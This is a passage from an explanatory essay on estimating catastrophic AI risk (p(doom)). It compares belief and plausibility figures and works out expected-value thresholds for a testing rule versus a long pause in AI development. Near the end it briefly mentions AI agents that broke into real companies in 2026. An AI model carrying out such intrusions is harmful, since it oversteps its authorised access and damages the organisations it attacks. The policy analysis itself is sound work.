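| The rest is confidence in no catastrophe, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
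| The rest is confidence in no catastrophe, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Experts 30% reliable, independent evidence, Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |
| Experts 30% reliable, same evidence | 5.2% | 75% |

The experts' original figures differed by only five percentage points, but the analyst's choices change belief by a factor of ten and move plausibility from 4% to 100%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that asking for belief and plausibility is still an attempt to quantify the unknowable.

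High plausibility is also a weak reason to act, because by this definition anything that nobody has evidence against is highly plausible. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Those two questions may be the most useful part of the proposal.

### Choices that do not need agreement

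*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that catastrophic AI risks often involve disputes about both the scenarios and the numbers in them, and that analysts have few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios. This makes it hard to compare policies or set limits on risk. But to make a particular decision, a government may only need to know whether the risk is above some threshold.

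A precaution is worthwhile if its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

$$p \times r \times V > c$$

Here p is the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, r is the share of that risk the precaution removes, V is the value of a life, and c is the cost per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person.

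One hypothetical policy, a testing rule, costs $100 per person and removes 1% of the risk. Another, a long pause in AI development, costs $50,000 per person, mostly in lost growth, and removes 25% of the risk.

| | Testing rule | Long pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $100 | $50,000 |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 0.12% | $120 | $3,000 |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 1% | $1,000 | $25,000 |
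| Expected benefit if the risk is 20% | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Worthwhile if the risk is above | 0.1% | 2% |

People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 20% should both support the testing rule. They should disagree about the pause, which is worthwhile at 20% but not at 1%. The median sceptic, at 0.12%, should just barely support the testing rule. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million should reject both the rule and the pause.

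The larger figures are only rough, because people can't spend money they don't have. They also count only people alive today. Jones's model justifies spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk in most scenarios, even with no value placed on future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk when the probabilities of doom in its model are set at 1%. It describes 1% as the very bottom of the range among AI experts, though many people in the forecasting studies gave far lower estimates.

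Disagreement about r can matter as much as disagreement about p. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk, which would make r negative. If they are right, no estimate of p could justify a pause, and the people most worried about AI should oppose one most strongly. Surveys that collect only p(doom) estimates can't resolve the disagreement about r.

P(doom) also depends on the precautions a forecaster expects people to take. Another reader of the 2024 essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If we were certain to deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. Similarly, a forecaster might give a low estimate for AI because they expect strict regulation. A forecaster can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody responds, but it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean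 for AI, since companies also make their systems more controllable to sell them.

Some people with low estimates already reason in terms of thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes a sceptic from the 2023 study who thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* similarly argues that while funders neglect cheap and effective precautions, it hardly matters for funding decisions whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 100%. Both arguments work for cheap measures like the testing rule but not for the pause, where 1% and 25% lead to opposite answers.

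People who expect very different futures can still agree on some measures. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) lists several, including independent audits, rules that make developers disclose more, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. Preparing for disasters also helps whatever their cause. On the Harvard panel, Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, argued that emergency managers should judge success by how much harm they avoid, so 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000 would count as a success.

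Narayanan and Kapoor reply that arguments from expected value justify too much. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could justify stopping AI development, so an enormous decision would rest on a number that nobody can defend. They add that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Restrictions would also affect some people more than others. A ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, for example, would hurt the people and companies that rely on them.

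This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a pause than for a testing rule, but it doesn't show that doing nothing is neutral. If the danger is real, AI companies are imposing it on people who never agreed to it. Jones compares AI to the Covid-19 pandemic, during which the US gave up about 4% of its national income to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. But officials could defend Covid restrictions by pointing to people who had already died. They could also defend a testing rule by pointing to the AI agents that broke into real companies in 2026. To defend a long pause, they would probably have to persuade the public that the disputed estimate is right.
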